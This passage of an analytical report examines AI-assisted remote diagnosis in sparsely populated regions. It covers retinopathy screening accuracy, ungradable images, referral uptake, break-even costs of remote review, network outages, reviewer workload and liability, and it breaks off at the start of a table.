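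ARDA has a much longer record in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. At small vision centres, technicians examine patients and an ophthalmologist reviews the cases by telemedicine. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients, 38% of them from rural sites. For severe or proliferative disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. ARDA graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease as moderate, but the programme's rules still sent them to a specialist. The sample excluded photographs on which the three graders could not agree, which were probably among the hardest to grade. The paper does not report what the telemedicine reviewers changed.

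Results were weaker at a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, first tested three commercial systems, whose specificity for any retinopathy ranged from 14% to 96%. They installed the best one and photographed 343 patients. For referable disease, the system had a sensitivity of 78.9% and a specificity of 98.1%.

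The paper also gives a sensitivity of 99.6% for retinopathy of any grade, but this cannot be right. The AI found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders in 189, so the AI must have missed at least 65. The counts fit if sensitivity and specificity were swapped in the paper, making the true sensitivity 64.7%. Anyone choosing a system based on the 99.6% figure would wrongly expect it to miss almost no cases.

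*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a different system in ten general practices in the North Denmark Region. Staff photographed 183 patients without dilating their pupils, and a specialist clinic later photographed them again with their pupils dilated. The AI detected 14 of 19 affected eyes.

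| Place | Patients | Disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ungradable according to people | Ungradable according to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilbara, Australia | 94 | Referable | 91.7% to 100% | 80.8% to 97.0% | 7.4% | 2.1% (ARDA), almost 13% (SELENA+) |
| Tamil Nadu, India | 4,537 | Severe or proliferative | 97.0% | 96.4% | 13.1% | 20.9% |
| Moga, India | 343 | Referable | 78.9% | 98.1% | 7.3% | 0.6% |
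| North Denmark | 183 | Any grade | 73.7% | 90.2% | 18.6% | 0% |

Some of the differences come from what each study counted and what it compared the AI with. Severe disease is easier to see than mild disease, which favours the Tamil Nadu result. In Australia and India, researchers compared the AI's grading with human grading of the same photographs, so disease that did not show in the photographs could not count as a miss. The Danish researchers used separate, better photographs for the comparison, a stricter test that comes closer to measuring whether the patient had the disease.

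### Photographs that are hard to read

In Tamil Nadu, patients whose photographs the AI could not grade went to a specialist. If the AI failed to grade 20.9% of patients, that would mean 209 referrals for every 1,000, more than all the false alarms in the Singapore example. Human graders could read at least 351 of the 947 photographs that ARDA had rejected, and in the Pilbara, ophthalmologists could read 54% of those that SELENA+ had rejected. Having a person check rejected photographs, and not only positive results, before patients travel could therefore save many journeys.

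Grading an unreadable photograph is a more dangerous error than rejecting a readable one. In Moga, the AI graded 46 of the 50 eyes that people considered ungradable. In North Denmark, it rejected none of the 68 photographs that people considered ungradable, and two of its five misses were among them. If the AI grades an unreadable photograph as normal, no specialist will see it in a service that checks only positive and rejected photographs. The person at the camera can best prevent this by taking another picture. Practice seems to help. In Moga, agreement between the AI and human graders about image quality rose from a kappa of 0 to 0.74 over four and a half months.

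Better equipment and preparation also help produce gradable images. In Finnmark, where every patient received dilating drops and the camera captured a wide view, only 7 of 600 images were ungradable. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* reports that researchers in a region of China with limited resources excluded 3.0% of eyes for poor image quality, though another 5.4% of patients had not completed the photography.

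Patients whose eyes are hard to photograph may also be more likely to need care. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, screened outpatients in Monrovia, Liberia, with a smartphone-based camera and an offline AI. The AI detected 10 of 11 patients with referable disease and had a specificity of 99.7%. Those figures cover only patients with at least one gradable eye. Among the 80 people who already knew they had diabetes, 28 had no gradable eye. The study also excluded 232 people whose eyes staff could not photograph properly, mostly because of dense cataracts. A later clinical examination found referable disease in a patient whose photograph had been ungradable.

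Even a sharp photograph may not show macular oedema. The Finnmark patients also had optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Photographs identified only 26 of the 37 patients in whom the scan showed oedema. A specialist who checks the photographs cannot be expected to find the other 11, so a remote programme could gain more from a scanner than from a second reader. In Moga, the AI detected oedema in only 9 of the 34 eyes in which human graders saw it in the photographs. A specialist could have corrected those misses, but only by checking photographs that the AI had cleared.

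### From referral to treatment

Finding disease helps only if the patient gets treatment, and few of these studies tracked whether patients did. In Moga, the programme referred 64 people. A month later, staff reached 28 of them by phone, and 9 had followed the advice. Five had gone to facilities that had no eye service. One had received laser treatment, and another had been advised to have injections into the eye. Of those who had not gone, 11 gave the harvest season as the reason. The number who sought care may be higher, since staff could not reach the other 36. In Monrovia, 218 of 739 people referred for any eye problem attended the eye clinic, although the clinic was in the same city.

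Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening as under usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Factors other than AI may explain much of this difference. Two of the studies compared patients who knew they had signs of disease with patients referred simply because they had diabetes, and some programmes added reminders or phone calls.

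A randomised trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of faster results. An AI graded every patient's images, and the 275 patients with referable disease received their results either at once or three to five days later, after human grading. Of those told at once, 51.5% attended follow-up, compared with 39.6% of those told later. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that attendance was higher among rural patients, so a long journey does not always keep people away.

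This finding complicates the case for checking positive results. In the Singapore example, the AI correctly flags 90 patients. At the Rwandan rates, about 46 of them would attend if they heard at once, but only about 36 if they had to wait for a human grader. The delay would therefore keep about 10 patients with disease from attending, roughly as many as the AI missed. But without the check, about 84 healthy people would also make the trip. The Pilbara service avoids this choice by having a doctor on call during the visit. Where that is impossible, staff could tell patients the AI's result is provisional, book the appointment straight away, and cancel it if the specialist disagrees.

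### Chest X-rays and ultrasound

The same three designs could apply to other images, but there is less evidence about them. *Implementation of AI-Driven Diagnostic Tools to Improve Access and Efficiency* (Ugwu, Obodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier reviews of AI in rural and low-resource care. One review found that AI reads images for tuberculosis with high sensitivity and specificity but needs testing in each new population. Another found that AI improves bedside ultrasound in low-resource settings but is hard to put into practice. The summaries do not include how often a specialist changed the AI's reading or whether the specialist was right, so readers cannot tell from them what the human check adds.

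A chest X-ray, like a retinal photograph, captures most of what the reader needs in one standard picture. The accuracy of X-ray readings can be judged more reliably, because a laboratory can test the patient's sputum for the tuberculosis bacterium without influence from the AI or the specialist. Ultrasound is harder to review because the picture depends on where the operator places the probe and how they angle it. A distant specialist cannot assess a part of the body that the probe never crossed. Software that helps a novice position the probe may help more than a later reading, and a specialist watching live could ask for another view.

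### Why a conversation is harder to check

Retinopathy screening checks for one condition and has only a few possible results. A patient who describes a headache or stomach pain could have any of hundreds of conditions, and the AI usually gives a list of possibilities rather than a positive or negative result. A service would have to decide which lists count as positive before it could send only those to a specialist. If it relied on the AI's own urgency rating, specialists would not see the emergencies that the AI had failed to rate as urgent.

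An ophthalmologist checking a retinal photograph sees the same image the AI read and can notice a bleed it missed, but a doctor reviewing a transcript sees only the answers to the questions the AI asked. High sensitivity in eye screening therefore doesn't show how often a reviewer would catch a missed heart attack in a typed history.

A specialist who only confirms or rejects the AI's retinopathy grade could miss other conditions that threaten a patient's sight, even if every grade is correct. In the Danish study, the specialist visit revealed other findings in 96 of the 183 patients, including cataracts and possible signs of glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Of the 218 people who had a full eye examination in Monrovia, 88 had cataracts and 35 had glaucoma, while only 10 had referable retinopathy.

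## What remote review costs in sparsely populated regions

Some costs of a remote review service are the same for ten patients a year as for a thousand. They include the camera and instruments, the connection, a room, training and often a yearly licence for the AI. Other costs rise with each patient, mainly the time of the on-site helper and the remote reviewer. When video fails, the service has to pay for an in-person visit.

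Remote review may avoid a patient's journey and lost working time, a specialist's trip to the region, or an evacuation by air. These savings grow with distance, but in a sparsely populated region the fixed costs are spread over few patients.

### The break-even volume

Let *F* be the yearly fixed cost, *A* the cost per patient of the alternative (usually a journey to a doctor) and *V* the variable cost per remote patient. The break-even volume, the number of patients a year above which the remote service costs less, is

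*N* = *F*/(*A* − *V*)

In a hypothetical example, a nurse and an AI assess patients at a remote clinic, and a doctor reviews every case by live video. The patients' alternative is a day trip to see a doctor in town.

| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Equipment, spread over its lifetime | €4,000 a year |
| Connection | €1,500 a year |
| Room | €3,500 a year |
| Training | €1,000 a year |
| AI licence and link to the record system | €8,000 a year |
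| On-site helper, 30 minutes | €20 per patient |
| Remote reviewer, 15 minutes | €30 per patient |
| Alternative: travel | €120 per patient |
| Alternative: lost work | €40 per patient |
| Alternative: doctor's appointment, 20 minutes | €40 per patient |

The service has a fixed cost of €18,000 a year. Reviewing a patient remotely costs another €50, while a journey to town costs €200, so each remote review saves €150. The service therefore breaks even at 120 patients a year.

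This assumes that nobody who has a remote visit still needs to travel. A patient who does costs €50 for the remote visit and then the full €200. If a share *t* of patients still travel, the formula becomes

*N* = *F*/((1 − *t*)*A* − *V*)

If a third of patients still have to travel, the average saving per patient falls from €150 to about €83, and the break-even volume rises to 216 patients. That share is realistic, since video was not enough for 35.5% of the children in the Catalan study, and *Standardizing Virtual Healthcare Deployment* reports that about 70% of remotely operated ultrasound examinations in Saskatchewan were good enough for diagnosis. If three-quarters of patients still had to travel, the example service could not break even at any volume.

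A small village might have only 60 suitable patients a year.

| Patients a year | Still travel | Cost if everyone travels | Cost with remote service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | None | €60,000 | €33,000 | Saves €27,000 |
| 300 | One third | €60,000 | €53,000 | Saves €7,000 |
| 60 | None | €12,000 | €21,000 | Loses €9,000 |
| 60 | One third | €12,000 | €25,000 | Loses €13,000 |

With 60 patients, the village service would break even if each journey cost €350, or €525 if a third of patients still had to travel. Costs that high are more plausible for a flight and a hotel than for a drive. Otherwise, the village would have to cut its fixed cost to €9,000, or to €5,000 if a third still travelled, for example by sharing the equipment with other services and the AI licence with other villages.

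### The Norwegian orthopaedic trial

The most detailed cost figures for a remote clinic come from a randomised trial in Troms, in northern Norway. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Telemedicine in Remote Orthopedic Consultations*, Buvik, Bergmo and colleagues (2019) followed 389 patients from four municipalities. At a regional medical centre, 199 patients saw an orthopaedic surgeon by video, while the other 190 travelled to the University Hospital of North Norway, 148 km from the centre. The video group had 302 consultations and the hospital group had 257.

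About four in ten patients were new referrals, and most of the others were having follow-up after surgery or an injury. A nurse with extra training in casts and clinical examination assisted at the centre, which had X-ray equipment. The trial excluded patients who needed an advanced physical examination, a CT or ultrasound scan, or an interpreter.

The table shows the costs that differed between the two arrangements, assuming 300 consultations a year. The surgeon's time was the same in both, so it does not appear.

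| Cost | Hospital | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and initial training, spread over five years | €0 | €3,605 a year |
| Line rental | €0 | €1,250 a year |
| Room | €0 | €3,542 a year |
| Nurse | €906 a year | €12,083 a year |
| Repeat visits at the hospital | €0 | €204 a year |
| Travel | €149 per consultation | €41 per consultation |
| Lost work | €34 per consultation | €11 per consultation |

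The video service cost €19,778 a year more to run and saved €131 in travel and lost work per consultation, so it broke even at 151 consultations a year. At an average of 1.5 consultations each, that is about 100 patients. With 300 consultations, the service saved about €19,500 a year. (The paper's abstract gives €18,616, which leaves out the €906 of nursing time saved at the hospital.)

The break-even volume depends heavily on distance. It would more than double, to 314 consultations, if the hospital were 90 km away instead of 148 km. Patients who went to the hospital spent more than four and a half hours travelling each way, and video saved an average of 7 hours and 40 minutes per round trip.

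Cheaper video equipment would lower the break-even volume only to 127 consultations, because the nurse accounts for well over half of the yearly cost. Buvik and colleagues treat the nurse as a fixed cost, equal to a fifth of a full-time post. If the centre paid for nursing only when patients came, at about €40 per consultation, the break-even volume would be about 90, based on their figures. A small clinic might therefore gain more from flexible nursing hours than from cheaper video equipment.

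Health results were similar in the two groups. Buvik and colleagues measured them in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which one year in full health counts as 1. The average gain over a year was 0.09 QALYs with video and 0.05 at the hospital, a difference that chance could explain (*P* = 0.29). This gives no sign that video was worse, though it does not prove that the two arrangements were equally good. Buvik and colleagues also cite the trial's companion paper, *Quality of care for remote orthopaedic consultations using telemedicine* (2016), as evidence that such consultations cause no serious adverse events.

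Only 3 of the 199 video patients needed another visit at the hospital because the surgeon could not examine them properly by video. This is far below the one-third rate in the worked example, probably because the trial excluded the patients least suited to video. A service that accepts all patients would likely have more repeat visits and a higher break-even volume.

The trial may understate the savings because it did not count the work missed by companions, whom more than a quarter of patients needed. The nurse also learned to treat more stable fractures locally, which avoided some referrals. However, the calculation includes the cost of initial training but not the cost of training new staff later.

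The saving in lost work depends heavily on who the patients are. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Telemedicine for Nonacute Headaches*, which reports a second trial from northern Norway, estimates that video saves a rural patient €249 in travel and €234 in lost work, the value of one working day. In the orthopaedic trial, the saving in lost work was about €23 per consultation, because many patients were retired, in school or already on sick leave.

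The cost also depends on who sits with the patient. The headache paper cites a trial of 2,094 patients in which joint video consultations cost €138 more than ordinary specialist visits. General practitioners joined the specialist in those consultations, and Buvik and colleagues note a recommendation to replace the general practitioners with nurses to reduce the cost.

### Australia, Canada and Alaska

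Savings per patient can be much larger when the alternative is an emergency transfer. *Cost-Effectiveness of Virtual Emergency Care Models* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 economic studies of remote emergency care, all of which reported favourable results. The main saving came from avoiding transfers, which fell by 31% to 73%.

In Australia's Virtual Rural Generalist Service, doctors treat patients in rural emergency departments, about three-quarters of the time by video. The service cost AUD 134 per patient, compared with AUD 240 for local or temporary doctors. The saving came from replacing doctors on site, so it would be smaller in a village without a doctor.

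A Canadian service that connects paediatric specialists with emergency teams cost CAD 2,033, compared with CAD 317 for ordinary care. It was still good value according to the study, at about CAD 65 for each year of life saved. The service would have failed a break-even test that counts only money.

Shankar and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on cost-effectiveness as high, which seems generous. Eleven of the 13 studies were models or observational studies. The rating also includes credit for a dose-response relationship, although this criterion does not apply according to the methods section. None of the services in the review consisted of a clinician checking an AI's diagnosis.

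Canada's northern territories spend roughly 5% to 20% of their health budgets on medical travel, according to *Environmental impact of portable MRI in remote Canadian settings*. Nunavut and the Northwest Territories have 32 to 53 medical evacuations per 1,000 residents each year. Such regions depend heavily on transport, but many of the patients transported need a hospital regardless of a remote reviewer's assessment.

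The same caution applies in northwest Alaska. *No "Golden Hour" in Alaska* (Rice, Williams and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,579 evacuations from 11 village clinics. Between 4.1% and 7.9% of villagers travel by air ambulance each year. Community health aides run most of the clinics, and they already consult a physician by telephone or video before deciding whether to call for an aircraft. An AI would therefore reduce evacuations only by helping to avoid some that these consultations don't already prevent. An unnecessary flight can also delay another patient, because the crew may still be busy when the next call comes.

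AuntMinnie's *Alaska telehealth project improves efficiency, access to care* gives an older estimate for Alaska's store-and-forward network. Users reported that the system prevented travel in 49% of 8,567 cases, and the network estimated its savings at $3 million to $9 million a year, excluding lodging. These figures are based on users' judgements, without a comparison group.

Screening by photograph can cost less than sending a specialist. *Economic evaluations of eye care services for Indigenous populations in high-income countries* describes a 2003 model for First Nations communities in Ontario, in which screening with retinal photographs cost $115 per patient, compared with $240 for a visiting specialist. Under the model's assumptions, photography would find 80% of disease among the people screened and the specialist 95%, but 80% of patients would come for photographs and only 55% for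 the specialist. Photography would therefore find about 64% of all disease in the community, compared with about 52% for the specialist.

### Live video and stored records

Store-and-forward review can have a much lower break-even point than live video. *Virtual Care Initiatives for Older Adults in Australia* reports that live remote dental examinations in care homes cost more than in-person ones, while store-and-forward review cost less than either.

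Written specialist advice saved money in *Virtual Interconsultations for Primary Care Referrals to Rheumatology*. Specialists settled 41.6% of referrals from primary care without a visit, and the programme would have broken even if they had settled 5.6%. It cost €25,303 and saved more than €230,000, but about half of the savings was working time that employers would otherwise have lost. Counting only the specialists' own time, the net saving was about €54,000.

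Distance also affects whether remote or in-person care is cheaper. *The role of telehealth models, including teleneuropsychology, in assessing decision-making capacity* cites a cost analysis in which remote consultations became cheaper once the round trip exceeded 76 minutes and there were at least four of them. A threshold this low is possible only when fixed costs are small, for instance because the clinic already owns the equipment. *Analysis of the costs of teleconsultation for the treatment of diabetes mellitus* found that remote consultations in Brazil cost slightly more than in-person visits, but less when the patient had to travel to another city.

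### Who pays and who saves

A service can save money for a region as a whole while raising costs for the organisation that runs it. *A Cost-Minimization Analysis of Teleconsultation Versus In-Person Care for Chronic Diseases* reports that teleconsultation in medically underserved parts of South Korea produced overall savings of $7.92 per visit for chronic disease, $9.61 for rehabilitation and $27.30 for dementia. Patients and their carers kept the savings, while the government and insurers spent more.

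The split was even clearer in a speech therapy trial described in *Telehealth versus face-to-face delivery of speech language pathology services*. Over a month, remote treatment cost the health system $1,076 per patient, compared with $1,020 for treatment in person. Patients' own costs were lower with remote treatment, at $247 compared with $831, because those treated in person travelled an average of 438 km. A hospital looking only at its own budget would see a small loss and might not start the service.

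Public refunds for travel change this calculation. Norway refunds most patients' travel apart from a small fee, so the health service keeps much of the money that video consultations save. For the health sector, the orthopaedic service broke even at 183 consultations a year, not far above the 151 for society as a whole. In British Columbia, by contrast, patients may pay a combined total of up to $30 million a year to reach health care, mostly for travel, according to *Estimating Patient and Family Costs and CO2 Emissions for Telehealth*.

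In Alaska, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for much of this travel. The Alaska Department of Health's *Annual Medicaid Reform Report FY2024* (2024) lists $71.1 million for non-emergency travel, including $45.6 million for flights. The department credits telehealth with avoiding some trips, but non-emergency travel spending rose by about 18% in a year. The federal government paid about 90% of the $95.1 million the programme spent on all medical transport, so most of the saving from an avoided flight goes to the federal government, even if a local clinic pays for the nurse and the camera.

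How hospitals divide the costs can also determine whether a small one joins. Shankar and colleagues describe a network in the American Pacific Northwest in which stroke specialists at a central hospital advise smaller hospitals by video. A small hospital's cost per QALY gained was $1,322 if the central hospital paid the full cost of setting up the service, and $50,687 if the small hospital paid for everything.

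### What eye screening adds

Eye screening is the main area in which economists have estimated the cost of AI with and without human checks. In their review, Leigh and colleagues rated 13 of the 18 studies as favourable to AI, three as neutral and two as unfavourable.

In rural areas, travel and lost work often cost about as much as medical care. In one model for rural China, AI screening and an eye examination together cost $3.08, slightly less than the patient's transport ($0.58) and lost income ($3.18). A cheaper AI reduces only the medical cost, so reducing travel and lost work requires moving the camera closer to the patient. Only five of the 18 studies used a societal perspective, which includes these costs.

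The price of the AI varied even more than its accuracy. Screening cost $1 per person in a Thai model and about $31 in an American one. AI saves most where graders' wages are high. In a model for Shanghai, AI screening cost $9.60 per person and remote reading by a specialist cost $10.10. The specialist was still the better value, although the model assumed that specialists never made mistakes.

The review also found weaknesses that matter in remote places. Few studies included the cost of technical failures or retaking photographs. About a third had financial links to AI companies. Only two allowed for different rates of follow-up attendance after AI and human screening, so the others could have underestimated the benefit of immediate results.

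An Australian model assumed that 20.9% of Indigenous patients and 67.1% of other patients would attend follow-up, and a Chinese model assumed 19% for rural patients and 57% for urban patients. Where attendance is near 20%, helping patients get to treatment could be worth more than making grading cheaper.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* that the most accurate version of a screening AI was not the most cost-effective. They modelled 30 years of annual screening for 251,535 people with diabetes in China. They compared 1,100 combinations of sensitivity and specificity by changing how readily the AI flagged disease.

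| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 93.3% | 87.7% |
| Most cost-effective overall | 96.3% | 80.4% |
| Most cost-effective in rural areas | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Most cost-effective in urban areas | 96.9% | 77.5% |

The most cost-effective setting cost $14.8 million more than the most accurate one and gained 839 more QALYs, at about $17,700 per QALY. Higher sensitivity was worth the extra false alarms because the blindness it prevents is both harmful and expensive. The best setting also depends on how much a health system will pay for a QALY. Wang and colleagues used a limit of $30,828, and a lower limit would favour a less sensitive AI.

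Rural areas needed higher specificity than cities partly because fewer of the people screened had referable disease (5.4% against 8.1%). For every 1,000 rural patients, moving from the most accurate setting to the best rural one would find about one more person with disease and refer about 20 more without it. In this model, the AI made the referral decision alone. If a person checked its positive results, a remote programme could probably use a more sensitive setting, because the checker would stop many false alarms before anyone travelled.

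### AI alone or with a human check

In Singapore, adding a human check to AI screening reduced the estimated cost. Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, put the yearly cost per patient at $77 for human grading, $66 for AI alone and $62 for AI followed by a human check of positive results. Human grading takes only about two minutes per case, according to Muoio, in *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading*, whereas a false alarm leads to a specialist appointment.

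The saving should be larger where the appointment involves a long journey. In the earlier example based on the Singapore model, people checked 254 positive results and removed 160 false alarms. If each unnecessary referral cost €200, checking would pay for itself at up to about €126 per case, provided the checkers did not wrongly clear patients with disease.

The order of the steps can change how cost-effective screening is. *Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2017) reports on two AI systems that could replace the first human grader in a London programme or filter photographs before that grader saw them. Both uses cost less than human grading alone, but filtering was less cost-effective than replacement. The Singapore result therefore does not show that adding a human step always saves money.

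### The added cost of checking an AI

Most cost figures from sparsely populated regions are for telemedicine, in which a distant clinician makes the diagnosis. They cover the camera, the nurse and the avoided journey, but not AI. No published study appears to have measured the added cost when a remote clinician reviews an AI's general diagnoses in a remote area. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* covers 19 uses of AI in health care and lists incomplete cost evaluations among the field's main gaps.

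To separate the two costs in the worked example, suppose the doctor would need 25 minutes per patient without the AI and 15 with it, a 40% saving similar to that in the g-AMIE study. Without the AI, the service would have a fixed cost of €10,000 and a variable cost of €70 per patient, and would break even at about 77 patients a year instead of 120. The AI saves €20 of the doctor's time per patient, so its €8,000 licence pays for itself only above 400 patients a year. At 300 patients, the service would save €27,000 with the AI and €29,000 without it, compared with sending everyone to town.

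The AI's pricing could reverse this result. In the Kenyan trial, the AI advised clinicians on site and cost about four US cents per patient. If the example service paid €1 per patient and no licence fee, the AI would save money from the first patient. One American eye-screening model in the review by Leigh and colleagues used assumed costs of $10,000 to acquire the AI at each site, $3,000 to connect it to other systems and $10,000 for continuing support. At €20,000 a year, the AI in the example would need 1,000 patients to cover its cost.

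Reviewer time affects the cost just as much. Requiring two doctors to approve each case, as Utah does for the acne service, would raise the cost of review in the example from €30 to €60, more than the €50 for one doctor working without AI. Sending only a third of cases to a reviewer would cut the cost of review to €10 per patient, and the licence would then pay for itself at 200 patients a year. But the AI would act without review in the other cases, and the calculation doesn't include the cost of its mistakes.

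Data from other tasks suggest that expert checking remains a substantial cost even when the AI is cheap. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, clinicians took a median of 3.6 minutes to extract information from a patient's record with AI help, compared with 9.4 minutes by hand. Computing was relatively cheap where a hospital already had the hardware, so experts' checking became the main recurring expense. Facts extracted from a record are easier to verify than diagnoses, so reviewing AI diagnoses may not save the same proportion of time.

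Video visits can also take longer than in-person visits, as they did in Catalonia, and a reviewer who distrusts the AI may repeat much of its history-taking. A clinic could measure the added time and travel by randomly assigning patients to the same video service with or without the AI. It would need to record the doctor's and helper's minutes, repeat visits and journeys. It would also need to record each patient's eventual diagnosis to check whether faster reviews missed more disease.

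## Whether a reviewer can be reached, and who is responsible

Remote review needs a working connection, a clinician who has time, and a legal basis for that clinician to act. Official statistics, interviews and legal texts show how far these conditions are met, but not how accurate the review is.

### Coverage and outages

By the end of 2025, 99.3% of Norwegian households could get broadband of at least 100 Mbit/s, according to *Utviklingen av gigabitsamfunnet flater ut* (2026), a report from Nkom, the national communications authority. Nkom's *Internett i Norge* (2026) puts basic 4G coverage at 100% of households. Coverage is lower when measured by land instead of households. In the sparsely built-up areas that make up 99% of the country, Nkom found basic mobile coverage of 83.6% in 2024, so someone injured far from home may have no signal.

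Coverage figures are also a poor guide to how often a link fails. Nationally, 81.4% of households can choose between three or more providers of 100 Mbit/s broadband, but only 35.9% can in sparsely built-up areas. Even where there are several providers, they may share one line. Nkom's *Risiko- og sårbarheitsanalyse for Innlandet og Buskerud* (2025) points out that several mobile networks in parts of the two inland counties depend on the same transmission supplier, and that some places have few cross-links between the main routes.

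Fibre breaks and power cuts are the most common causes of outages, according to the Norwegian government's (Regjeringen) *Nasjonal sikkerhetsplan for digital infrastruktur*. Inside Telecom's *Mistet mobildekningen tre ganger på to uker* reports that the southern valley of Ljoslandsdalen lost mobile coverage three times in two weeks. The last time, a tree fell on a fibre line, and the line gave way when the snow came.

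Storm Amy cut off a much larger area in October 2025. Lunde (2026), in *Evalueringsrapport etter ekstremværet Amy*, reviewed the response in Innlandet county, where about 20,000 customers lost power at the peak. Where the power was off for more than 12 hours, mobile phones, the internet and the emergency radio network failed almost completely. Norwegians have electricity 99.98% of the time, or all but two hours in an average year, but that average is little help in planning for a storm like this.

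The storm also cut off the telephones and emergency radio at the local hospital in Tynset, and probably its contact with ambulances. The hospital's CT scanner stopped because it was not connected to the backup generator. Lunde reports no deaths or serious injuries, and several municipal centres regained their networks overnight. Still, if all of a service's reviewers work at the nearest hospital, one storm could cut off both the remote site and its reviewers. Having some reviewers in another region would be safer.

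Telenor's *Building robust Nordic networks for a resilient society* describes a public programme in Norway that gives selected base stations and their main transmission routes at least 72 hours of backup power. A remote clinic would need to find out whether the programme covers its base station.

Elsewhere, basic access is still a problem. About 78% of rural households in Iran have mobile internet, according to 2024 government figures cited in *Between Hope and Skepticism* (Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues, 2026). However, speeds vary and power cuts interrupt the service. Speakers at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Advancing Diagnostic Excellence in Rural Areas* (2026) said that broadband remains a barrier to rural telehealth in the United States. One of them, a physician in western Alaska, stressed that diagnosis there depends on keeping in contact with the villages, and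 described a storm that left all 587 residents of one village without homes.

### When no reviewer answers

During Storm Amy, satellite phones were the only working link in some municipalities, but Tolga reported trouble with them too. In Tynset, the charity Norwegian People's Aid restored local mobile coverage with a portable base station connected by satellite. A portable station for the emergency radio network was no longer in the county, because the forecast had suggested that Telemark would need it more.

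A satellite phone lets the helper describe a rash but not show it. In Haiti, nurses on the telephone missed more than half of the cases of fast breathing. An ordinary telephone may also fail when the internet does. *Internet Outage Disrupts Garberville Area, Knocks Out Phones at Rural Health Center* (2026) reports that an outage in northern California in April 2026 cut off a rural clinic's phones.

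The clinic can also store the record and send it when the connection returns. This works for a mild rash but not for chest pain. It also requires the AI to run on local equipment. *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chowhan, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for rural Rajasthan, India. The system is designed to work offline once installed, but a doctor must approve any prescription before the system can issue it.

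A service needs a rule for what the AI may do while waiting for a reviewer. A cautious rule would let the AI raise the level of care but not lower it. The AI could continue taking the history, ask the helper to repeat a reading, show standing first-aid instructions and recommend an urgent transfer. It could not tell a patient that a symptom was harmless, cancel a transfer or start a new medicine. Each level of urgency would have a time limit, after which the helper would follow a written protocol. Lunde recommends keeping important emergency documents on paper, and these protocols should be among them.

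This rule would cause some unnecessary journeys, because no reviewer could stop a needless referral. It also fails when a storm cuts the link and closes the road. The helper may then have to choose between an unreviewed treatment and none, so the service should agree beforehand on the few treatments it would allow without review, such as adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Renewing a long-standing prescription, which the Utah pilot eventually allows without prior review, is much less risky than starting a new one.

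### Reviewers' time

Remote review can direct scarce clinicians' time to where patients need it, but it does not give them more time. Chowhan and colleagues report that India's national telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, has provided more than 150 million consultations since 2020, and they name the mental load on doctors with many patients as one limit on quality. The service averages more than 60,000 consultations a day, so if checking an AI's suggestions added one minute to each, doctors would need another 1,000 hours a day.

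The total does not show how long patients waited or how long each consultation lasted. Simple queueing theory shows why both matter. Suppose that patients arrive at random and that one reviewer takes them in order. If *s* is the average review time and *ρ* the share of the reviewer's time that is occupied, the average wait before review starts is about

*W* = *s* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

The formula assumes that review times vary widely. The last row of the table uses the equivalent formula for two reviewers.

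| Arrangement | Cases per hour | Minutes per review | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, quiet period | 3 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| One reviewer, busy period | 5 | 10 | 50 minutes |
| One reviewer, slightly slower | 5 | 11 | 2 hours |
| One reviewer, slightly faster | 5 | 8 | 16 minutes |
| Two districts sharing two reviewers | 10 | 10 | 23 minutes |

For a busy reviewer, one extra minute per case more than doubles the wait. An AI that saves two minutes per case would cut the wait by two-thirds, but one that produces long notes could make it much longer. Sharing reviewers between districts also helps without adding doctors, because one reviewer can take cases while another is busy. This is the main staffing benefit of remote review.

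A long queue also encourages reviewers to approve cases too quickly. In Rajasthan, this could affect later patients as well, because the system adds each consultation the doctor has verified to the records it uses for future suggestions, including any mistakes a hurried doctor leaves in place or introduces. The system's published accuracy would not reveal this problem, because it was measured against the category the doctor saved after seeing the AI's suggestion. By that measure, the system chose the correct one of 21 broad categories in 87.2% of 4,401 consultations.

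The reviewer does not always have to be a doctor. In western Alaska's Yukon–Kuskokwim Delta, about 26,000 people live in more than 50 villages, hundreds of miles from the nearest hospital. Local health aides, many with only a high-school education, examine patients using a structured manual and report to a physician, nurse practitioner or physician associate. A service could similarly reserve its doctors for cases that other clinicians find difficult.

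### Who answers for an error

The law is unclear about how to divide responsibility when several people contribute to a remote diagnosis. Gamus and colleagues found no legal framework for accountability in consultations with a patient, an on-site helper and a distant physician. Using AI adds another party, its supplier. Huang, Williams and Helle (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence in rural health care*, a National Rural Health Association policy paper, that liability for AI-influenced decisions in the United States is "largely unresolved". They add that the problem is worse in rural areas, where clinics have less access to legal advice.

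One reasonable approach is to assign each duty to whoever could have prevented the error. The table applies this idea to the failures described earlier, as a proposal for a service agreement and not a statement of current law.

| Failure | Who could best have prevented it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
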